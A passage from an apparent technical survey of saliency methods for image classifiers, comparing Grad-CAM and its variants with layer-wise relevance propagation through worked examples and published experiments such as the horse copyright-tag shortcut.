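Selvaraju and colleagues also used the heatmaps to find a fault in a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same source but was only 82% accurate on a gender-balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

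They then added photographs of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same. After retraining, test accuracy rose to 90%, and the maps for their examples marked the white coat, the stethoscope and the short sleeves.

This is the most convincing of these experiments, because the diagnosis led to a change in the data, which improved a result that doesn't depend on heatmaps. It doesn't show that the heatmaps were necessary, because the errors on the balanced test set and a count of men and women in the training images would have pointed to the same bias.

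#### A map for a class the network has ruled out

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to such manipulation.

This is useful for finding the dog, but the map for "boxer" is easy to misread when used to explain the network's answer. Rescaling gives every map the same range, so the map for a class with almost no probability can look as strong as the map for the class the network predicted. A published heatmap means little unless the caption names the class and gives the network's output for it.

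### Captions and questions

The target in Grad-CAM doesn't have to be a class. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning system in which VGG-16 processes the image and a recurrent network generates the caption. They used the log probability of the whole caption as the target and backpropagated it to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the map highlighted both but not a woman nearby.

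They took captions for image regions, with their boxes, from another system and measured the ratio of the heatmap's strength inside each box to its strength outside. A uniform map would have a ratio of 1. Grad-CAM had 3.27, guided backpropagation 2.32 and Guided Grad-CAM 6.38, although the captioning model being explained was trained without boxes. Single words were harder to locate. On 1000 images, the highest point of the map for a word such as "bus" fell on a matching object only 30% of the time.

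In visual question answering, a network receives an image and a question and chooses from about a thousand possible answers. Grad-CAM then uses the score of an answer in place of the class score. When one network was asked about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.60, much higher than for the classifiers. The correlation with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions was only 0.136. The two figures measure different things, since a faithful map should differ from the human one when a network answers from unusual cues. In the same experiments, for example, a network answered "tennis ball" when asked what a player was hitting, but its map left out the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that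 it had guessed from the context.

### What averaging loses

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, the average of its gradients over all positions, and applies it to the whole feature map. If the network uses the same channel differently in different places, the weight doesn't reflect those differences.

A made-up channel with two positions shows the problem. Its activations are 2 and 4, and a linear layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0, so the score is $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 4 = 2$. The gradients of the score with respect to the activations are 1 and 0.

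| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 | |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | |
| Grad-CAM (mean gradient 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Grad-CAM marks the second position twice as strongly as the first, although changing the activation there does not affect the score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient divides the score correctly between the two positions. Averaging the gradients can also hide a channel that affects the score. If the gradients were 1 and −1, their mean would be zero and the channel would vanish from the map, even though it would lower the score by 2.

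Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which leaves out the averaging:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}\, A_k(x,y).$$

HiResCAM takes as much computation as Grad-CAM. If the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolution, the gradient is that layer's weights, and the values of $H_c$ add up to the class score apart from the layer's constant term, so the map shows exactly how much each grid position contributed. This is not guaranteed for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or for maps computed at earlier layers of any network. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network that ends with a single fully connected layer after the last convolution.

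Many common networks do not have this problem. In a ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, global average pooling makes the gradient the same at every position of the last convolutional layer, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map for that layer. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet to make the methods differ.

An experiment on Pascal VOC 2012 measured the distance between each method's map and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, so the experiment only tests Grad-CAM, whose maps differed from those locations for every class. For the ResNet, the distance ranged from 0.63 for "sofa" to 3.03 for "airplane". Yet Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects slightly more, with a mean intersection over union of 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps found Grad-CAM's bigger,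 smoother and more focused on the object for most classes.

So the less faithful method localizes objects better and looks better to people. Draelos and Carin conclude, like *RISE*, that overlap with an object can't show whether an explanation is correct. They also show how the error could mislead a doctor. For two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs, whereas Grad-CAM suggested the network had relied on the heart and chest wall.

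#### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom of the image, so a correct explanation must give that part no importance. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer. The rows above still respond to some of the image beneath them, because each cell depends on a wide area, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The network still learned to classify ImageNet, with the right class among its first five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the change.

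They then made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. They made one set by pasting together strips of two photographs, and the other with an image generator. They scored each heatmap by dividing its strength in the strip by its strength over the whole image, where strength is the square root of the sum of the squared values. On a scale of 0 to 100, a correct map scores 0 and a uniform map would score about 49.

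Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the pasted images and 21.6 on the generated ones. As the two positions in the table above illustrate, a channel that responds to animal faces gets a positive weight because of the upper animal, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to the lower animal too. The map therefore highlights the lower animal even though the network didn't use it.

HiResCAM scored 0 on both sets, since the gradient is zero in the blocked rows. But its map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, while only 24% is hidden from the network. The unblocked rows of the grid depend on a much larger part of the image than the area directly beneath them, and the enlarged map doesn't show this. HiResCAM therefore corrects the weighting of the grid but still assumes that each cell represents its own patch of the image.

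Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a small network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer that doesn't use the lower half of the grid. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including in the unused half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. With random weights, the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and its expected value becomes positive because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The experiment shows that the effect also occurs in a trained network, whose weights aren't random.

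### The variants and what each one changes

Dozens of methods modify Grad-CAM. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) describes the family with one formula, a weighted sum of feature maps followed by a ReLU, with either one weight per channel or one per position. Most variants differ only in how they compute the weights. Relevance-CAM, for example, computes them with LRP.

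#### Changing the gradients: Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) observe in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM favours channels that respond over a large area. In their example, three feature maps with 80 positions each respond to different parts or instances of an object, at 15, 4 and 2 positions. If the gradient is 1 wherever the channel responds and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts or instances fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and takes a weighted sum of the rest, with coefficients meant to make up for the difference in area. Like Grad-CAM, it needs only one backward pass.

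The Grad-CAM++ paper tested the method by multiplying each photograph by its heatmap, so that unmarked regions go dark, and measuring how far the probability of the class fell. On ImageNet with VGG-16, it fell by 36.8% on average for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. This test favors large maps, because a heatmap with the maximum value everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged and get a perfect result.

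Lerma and Lucas examined the coefficients and found that they hardly do anything. In the form that software uses, the coefficient at a position is

$$\frac{1}{2 + g \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y)},$$

where $g$ is the gradient at that position. The second term in the denominator is usually small, so the coefficient stays close to one half. For one image in VGG-16, most values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. Occasionally the denominator comes close to zero, and over 10,000 images the coefficient reached extremes of about −1,400,000 and 560,000, for which they see no justification. They also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations.

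If the coefficients are nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ should behave like Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. Lerma and Lucas compared the three methods on the 4219 images for which the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5, again darkening the unmarked regions. With maps computed from the class score, the remaining probability was 1.24 times as high for Grad-CAM++ as for Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high for the version without negative gradients. With maps computed from the probability, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dropping the negative gradients rather than from the more elaborate formula.

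*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also keeps only positive gradients but doesn't average them. It multiplies each position's activation by the gradient at that position, or by zero if the gradient is negative. Activations of 2 and 4 with gradients of 1 and 0 give 2 and 0, the same as in HiResCAM. LayerCAM is designed to produce usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and it again needs only one backward pass.

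#### Doing without gradients: Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

A gradient describes only small changes. Two methods measure the effect of a whole feature map by running the network again.

Score-CAM, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), enlarges each channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and uses it as a mask that leaves visible only the regions where the channel responds. It then sets the channel's weight by comparing the network's score for the masked image with its score for a baseline image. In the version given by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a softmax over the channels then makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class.

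*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the relative drop in the score as that map's weight. In the 2 by 2 example, removing the first channel lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, and removing the second lowers it to 1. The weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, in the same proportion as CAM's because both channels have the same mean. In general, a channel with larger activations gets a larger weight than CAM would give it.

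Both methods need one forward pass per channel, which means hundreds or even thousands of passes for one heatmap, according to *Cluster-CAM* (2023). Several later methods try to reduce this computation. According to Eshghi and colleagues, Ablation-CAM++ removes feature maps in groups, and ReciproCAM masks grid positions instead of channels, with a much shorter reported running time than Score-CAM.

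Measuring the weights more directly doesn't help with the averaging problem. In the example with activations 2 and 4, removing the channel lowers the score from 2 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives the channel a weight of 1 and returns 2 and 4, with the second position still the strongest. The test with the unseen strip confirms this on a real network. It is also a rare comparison of many variants on the same network and images. The last column gives the score on the pasted images.

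| Method | What sets the weight | One weight per | Passes for one heatmap | Strength in the unseen strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | mean gradient | channel | 1 forward, 1 backward | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted positive gradients | channel | 1 forward, 1 backward | 28.8 |
| Score-CAM | score of the masked image | channel | 1 forward per channel | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | drop when the channel is removed | channel | 1 forward per channel | 21.0 |
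| HiResCAM | gradient at the position | position | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.0 |

The results for single images varied by about 10 points around most of these averages, so the small lead of Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM over Grad-CAM is weak evidence that they are better. Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM, which it was meant to improve. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class and shows the main pattern shared by the feature maps, scored 51.7, no better than a uniform map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test LayerCAM, but its map must also be zero in the blocked rows of the grid, because the gradient is zero there.

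#### Changing the target: Finer-CAM

All of these methods explain the score of one class by itself. For two similar species of bird, the same feathers may raise both scores, and the two heatmaps look alike. *Finer-CAM* (2025) compares the target class with similar classes and keeps what sets it apart. The 2 by 2 example shows the idea. Subtracting the second class's map from the first gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

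and after the ReLU only the top left remains. The bottom cells are evidence for the first class, but they are stronger evidence for the second, so they don't help to tell the two apart.

The user can adjust the strength of the comparison, from a weak one that keeps the object's outline to a strong one that keeps only the distinguishing details. Finer-CAM works on top of various CAM methods and keeps CAM's efficiency. Unlike the methods that try to spread the map over the whole object, it narrows the map further, which makes it well suited to explaining why the network chose one species over another.

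## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide a prediction among the pixels?

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, and the values in its map may not add up to the class score after the ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues to the pixels and is designed to keep the total the same at every layer. It starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and repeats this until every pixel has a number.

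In PLOS ONE, Bach and colleagues applied LRP to both neural networks and bag-of-words classifiers, which were still common in 2015. A bag-of-words classifier compares small patches of an image with a vocabulary of typical patches, records how strongly each entry is present, and passes that record to a support vector machine (SVM), which scores the image. LRP divides the score among the vocabulary entries, then among the patches, and then spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the pixels it covers. In one experiment, the classifier had learned to tell whether a drawing contained a polygon. The heatmap was positive near polygons and weakly negative near circles, although the training labels did not include the shapes' locations.

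Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints and allowed any rule that satisfies them. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and different rules can produce considerably different heatmaps for the same image and network.

### Conservation and the basic rule

A neuron $j$ multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_{ij}$, adds the products to get $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, and applies a ReLU. Suppose LRP has already given this neuron the relevance $R_j$. It now sends a portion $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ to each input, and each input adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds:

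$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

If both equations hold everywhere, relevance is conserved all the way from the class score to the pixels. The size of each portion is still open. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0, makes an input's share of the relevance equal to its share of the neuron's sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. In max pooling, the largest value in each window receives all the relevance, because only that value was passed forward.

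Here is a made-up network with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1, \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2 = 5.$$

The output starts with a relevance of 5. Of this, $h_1$ contributed 3 and $h_2$ contributed 2, so those are their relevances. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to the sum in $h_1$, and they receive relevances of 2 and 1 from it. They contributed 2 and −1 to the sum in $h_2$, which is only 1, so their shares are 200% and −100%, and the relevance of 2 splits into 4 and −2.

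| | From $h_1$ | From $h_2$ | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Another rule in the family divides a neuron's relevance only among the inputs that raised its sum. Nothing changes at $h_1$, but $x_1$ now receives all of the relevance of $h_2$. The result is 4 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. These still add up to 5, so both rules satisfy conservation, but $x_2$ now counts as evidence for the output instead of against it.

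Removing one input at a time doesn't settle which rule is better. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 5 to 6, which matches the basic rule's −1. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 1, which matches the positive-only rule's 4. The drop is 4 rather than 6 because the ReLU keeps $h_2$ from going below zero.

Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum, so the basic rule no longer conserves relevance exactly. If a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and its bias contributes 1, the inputs receive three quarters of the relevance and the bias absorbs the rest. Bach and colleagues suggest that the inputs can share the bias's portion if necessary.

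### When LRP is the gradient times the input

Near the inputs in the example, the network computes $y = (x_1 + x_2) + 2(x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2$. The gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 and −1, the same result as the basic rule.

This is no coincidence. Suppose each neuron in a layer has a relevance equal to its activation times its gradient, $h_j \,\partial y/\partial h_j$. An active ReLU neuron without a bias has $h_j = z_j$, so $z_j$ cancels in the basic rule. With the sums running over the active neurons, since the others have zero relevance,

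$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j} = x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

The last step uses the chain rule. The assumption holds for the output neuron, whose relevance is $y \times 1$, so the result holds layer by layer down to the pixels.

LRP equals gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, under either the basic rule or the epsilon rule described below as its constant goes to zero. If the network has biases and $z_j$ includes them, the two methods still agree, but the relevances no longer add up to the score. If $z_j$ leaves the biases out, the methods differ.

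*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) extends the equivalence between the basic rule and gradient times input to other piecewise linear activations, and remarks that it calls the usefulness of LRP into question. This is fair for the basic rule, since any deep learning library can compute the same heatmap in one backward pass. Anything LRP adds to gradient times input must therefore come from its other rules. The equivalence also connects LRP to the CAM family. If the basic rule stops at the last convolutional layer and adds up the relevance of all channels at each position, it produces, under these conditions, the HiResCAM map, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

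### What the other rules fix

The basic rule works poorly when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contribute 4, 2 and −5, which add up to 1, the rule gives the inputs 8, 4 and −10. These numbers are much larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided, and they can grow further as the sum gets closer to zero. Over many layers, large portions of opposite sign make the heatmap noisy.

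The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

This prevents division by zero and reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose inputs cancel. However, relevance is no longer conserved, because the constant absorbs part of it. In the two-neuron network, using $\epsilon = 1$ between the inputs and the hidden neurons gives the inputs relevances of 3.5 and −0.25. The total falls to 3.25. $h_2$, where the inputs partly cancel, loses half its relevance, while $h_1$ loses a quarter.

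The gamma rule keeps the negative contributions but amplifies the positive ones. It replaces every weight $w_{ij}$ with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+}$, where $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, the result approaches the positive-only rule's, at least when the inputs aren't negative. In the two-neuron network, $\gamma = 1$ gives about 4.67 and 0.33, which lie between the basic rule's 6 and −1 and the positive-only rule's 4 and 1.

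The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. Let $p_{ij}$ be the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let $n_{ij}$ be the same for negative contributions. With $P_j$ and $N_j$ as their sums over all the inputs of neuron $j$,

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \alpha R_j\,\frac{p_{ij}}{P_j} - \beta R_j\,\frac{n_{ij}}{N_j}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

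Positive and negative contributions can't cancel in either denominator, so the portions stay in proportion to the relevance. Choosing $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule. The other common choice, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, produces sharper heatmaps, as Samek and colleagues noted in the paper with the scooter example. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also reports that a nonzero $\beta$ makes image heatmaps sparser.

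Here is how the rules divide the relevance of 2 in the neuron above:

| Rule | Input contributing 4 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 4 | −10 | 2 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | 4 | 2 | −5 | 1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.29 | 1.14 | −1.43 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2.67 | 1.33 | −2 | 2 |
| Positive-only | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |

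Two details of the alpha-beta rule can cause errors in implementation. If a neuron has no negative contributions, as with $h_1$, the second fraction is zero divided by zero. With $\alpha = 2$, the neuron would then pass on twice its relevance unless the software treats it as a special case. The sign of $\beta$ also varies between papers. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta = -1$ is the same as $\beta = 1$ in papers that use a minus sign. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) combines the plus sign with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which would triple the relevance in every layer if implemented as printed.

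### Different rules at different depths

Practitioners rarely use one rule for a whole network. The EEG study uses a common combination, applying the epsilon rule to the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. The iNNvestigate software package offers this combination as two presets, one with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ and one with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$.

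Different layers need different propagation rules because they do different jobs. The few fully connected layers near the output weigh evidence for one class against evidence for others, so a rule there should preserve negative contributions. In the many convolutional layers below them, each neuron adds up a large number of small positive and negative contributions. The basic rule would amplify the cancellations between these contributions from layer to layer, while the gamma and alpha-beta rules limit this effect. Using the positive-only rule in every layer gives smooth heatmaps that hardly depend on the later layers of the network.

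The pixels need a separate rule because any rule that multiplies by the input gives no relevance to a pixel with the value zero. This is a problem for networks that play Atari games with a black background. For these networks, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the positive-only rule in most layers and the $w^2$ rule in the first layer. The $w^2$ rule ignores the pixel values and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The flat rule ignores the weights too and gives every input the same share.

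Researchers have no agreed way to choose among these combinations. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) names this as the main problem with the modified rules, since users have to tune the constants and mix the rules to suit each dataset. If they make adjustments until the heatmap looks right, it may only show what they expected to see.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the rules from a general principle. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus its gradient times the distance from it. If the function is zero at the reference point $\tilde{x}$, the approximation is already a division among the inputs:

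$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Bach and colleagues considered doing this for the whole network but found no good way to choose the reference image. A search close to the original photograph can end at an image that looks identical to it, so the differences between the two explain nothing. A straight line from the photograph to an image of another class is likely to pass through images unlike any real photograph.

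Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time instead. It treats the neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, and Samek and colleagues argue that this holds approximately in the lower layers too. In the two-neuron network, the relevance of $h_2$ is then $2(x_1 - x_2)$ when the neuron is active. This function has gradient $(2, -2)$ and reaches zero where $x_1 = x_2$. Any point on that line can serve as the reference, and each choice leads to a different rule. The last column adds the relevance from $h_1$ under the same rule.

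| Reference point for $h_2$ | Relevance from $h_2$ to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Resulting rule | Final relevance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 and −2 | basic | 6 and −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | positive-only | 4 and 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1 and 1 | $w^2$ | 2.5 and 2.5 |

The theory makes the rules easier to understand because each one compares the input with a definite alternative. But we still have to make an arbitrary choice, now of a reference point instead of a rule. The point (1.5, 1.5) is closest to the actual input, (1, 1) changes only the input that raised the neuron's sum, and (0, 0) is a blank image. Each is a reasonable choice, and nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer one over the others.

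Different neurons can also have different reference points. Under the $w^2$ rule, the reference for $h_1$ is (0.5, −0.5) and the one for $h_2$ is (1.5, 1.5), so no single image serves as the reference for the whole heatmap. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were outputs of ReLUs, the value −0.5 couldn't occur. The derivation also doesn't cover every rule in use. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that the derivation yields the alpha-beta rule only for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The popular setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ can be justified only by how well it works in practice.

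### The region-perturbation test

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested how well layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works. They compared it with gradient saliency and the deconvolutional network, using a random ordering as the baseline. They used 5040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. They left the trained networks unchanged and made each heatmap for the class that the network predicted.

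For every image they divided the picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the heatmap. They then replaced the squares with random colours, starting with the highest-ranked one, and recorded the network's output after each step. After 100 squares, 15.7% of the image was gone. They repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random colours. The result is the average drop in the output over all steps, including the start:

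$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the published figure is the mean over all images. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, and larger values are better.

LRP had the largest values on all three collections, followed by the deconvolutional network. On SUN397, gradient saliency did worse than the random ordering. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network having trained on MIT Places and its gradients being unreliable on unfamiliar images. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, although they hadn't tuned either. LRP's heatmaps were also the simplest, measured by compressed file size. On ImageNet, the files averaged 154 KB for LRP, 164 KB for the deconvolutional network and 177 KB for gradient saliency.

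This is good evidence that LRP ranks regions better than the two older methods, but weaker evidence for LRP's central claim that the relevance values add up to the prediction. The test uses only the order of the squares, so a heatmap without this property could score just as well. One tested setting, $\epsilon = 100$, can absorb most of the relevance without changing the order much. Squares of random colour also make the picture unlike any photograph, so the noise itself may cause part of the drop.

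Samek and colleagues acknowledge that gradient saliency, one of the methods they compared with LRP, shows how the output would change and isn't meant to divide it among the pixels. They didn't test gradient times input, so the experiment can't show how much of LRP's lead comes from its rules and how much from multiplying by the input. Grad-CAM wasn't tested either, because it didn't exist yet. All five researchers had helped invent LRP, which makes independent tests more valuable.

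### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known success of LRP involves a Fisher vector classifier, which is a refined relative of the bag-of-words classifier and not a neural network. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared it with a convolutional network on Pascal VOC 2007. The first author, Sebastian Bach, later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and the 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors continues the same work.

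The network was much better overall than the Fisher vector classifier, with a mean average precision of 72.1% compared with 60.0%, but on horses the two were nearly equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%. Even so, the network's heatmap showed relevance on the horse and rider, whereas the Fisher vector classifier's showed it mostly in the bottom left corner of the picture, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had one, and researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing.

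Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the explanation by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. They compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

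They also explain why the classifier could learn such a shortcut. The classifier computes its features separately for eight overlapping areas of the picture, so it can easily pick out a mark that always appears near the same corner. Its training set was small, and many of the horse photographs without a tag came from show-jumping events, where the hurdles provided another clue. The neural network was first trained on ImageNet, which has far more varied pictures of animals.

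The "boat" class shows a similar pattern, but the clue, water, is more natural. The Fisher vector classifier drew most of its evidence from the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The outline of the wreck still gave the network evidence for a boat.

The edited photographs make the horse case convincing. The heatmap highlighted the tag, and cutting the tag out showed that the classifier depended on it. Accuracy on the test images couldn't have revealed the fault, because those images had the same tags. Grad-CAM couldn't have been used here, since a Fisher vector classifier has no convolutional feature maps.

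A propagation rule can be useful without conserving relevance. For example, *Analyzing Classifiers* used the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 100$ because it produced the best Fisher vector heatmaps in a perturbation test.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and people miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same size and groups similar ones, so that a person only has to inspect the groups. SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles with other signs of show jumping.

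SpRAy then exposed a shortcut in the convolutional network, which had looked sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the empty margins by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the shortcut when they examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

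### LRP and Grad-CAM compared

LRP's most visible advantage is its resolution. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it gives 50,176 values, while Grad-CAM on VGG-16 gives a map of 196 values that is then enlarged to the size of the image. An LRP heatmap can follow the outline of a boat or highlight a tag in a corner. Because relevances are shares of a total, researchers can also add them up over any region to compare an object with its surroundings. The fine detail does not guarantee accuracy, however, because each pixel's value depends on the rules used in all the layers above it.

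LRP can also show evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM's ReLU removes. Samek and colleagues illustrate this by asking why a handwritten 3 might be a 9. The heatmap has negative relevance at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing the loop, and positive relevance at the lower left, where neither digit has a stroke. But the sign of the relevance is only as reliable as the propagation rule used. In the two-neuron network, changing the rule changed the relevance of $x_2$ from −1 to 1, and the positive-only rule can't show negative evidence when the class score is positive.

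In Grad-CAM, the user chooses a target and a layer, usually the last convolutional layer. In LRP, the user must choose a rule for each layer, values for the constants, a separate rule for the pixels and how to treat the biases. Readers can't reproduce a paper's LRP heatmaps from the name of the method alone.

LRP also takes more work to program. Grad-CAM needs only the activations and gradients of one layer, which every deep learning library provides. LRP needs a backward rule for every type of layer in the network, and some types don't fit the standard formula. One is batch normalization, which after training multiplies each channel by a fixed factor and adds a constant. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) follows a recommendation to merge it into the neighbouring linear layer before running LRP. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks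 with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) extends LRP to a type of layer found in older networks, which divides an activation by a quantity that depends on neighbouring activations. Toolboxes now cover the common cases, but a new architecture may need new rules.

*Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combines LRP with Grad-CAM. It runs LRP from the class score back to a chosen convolutional layer and weights each channel by the relevance that reaches it. The rest works as in Grad-CAM. Lee and colleagues avoid gradients because in a deep network they can change erratically between similar inputs, which makes them poor weights for layers far from the output. Score-CAM also avoids gradients, but Lee and colleagues say it is usually more than 500 times slower than Relevance-CAM.

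The Relevance-CAM paper reports that its method recognises and locates objects better than other CAM methods in layers of any depth. That would be an advantage over Grad-CAM in earlier layers, although the comparison comes from the same paper.

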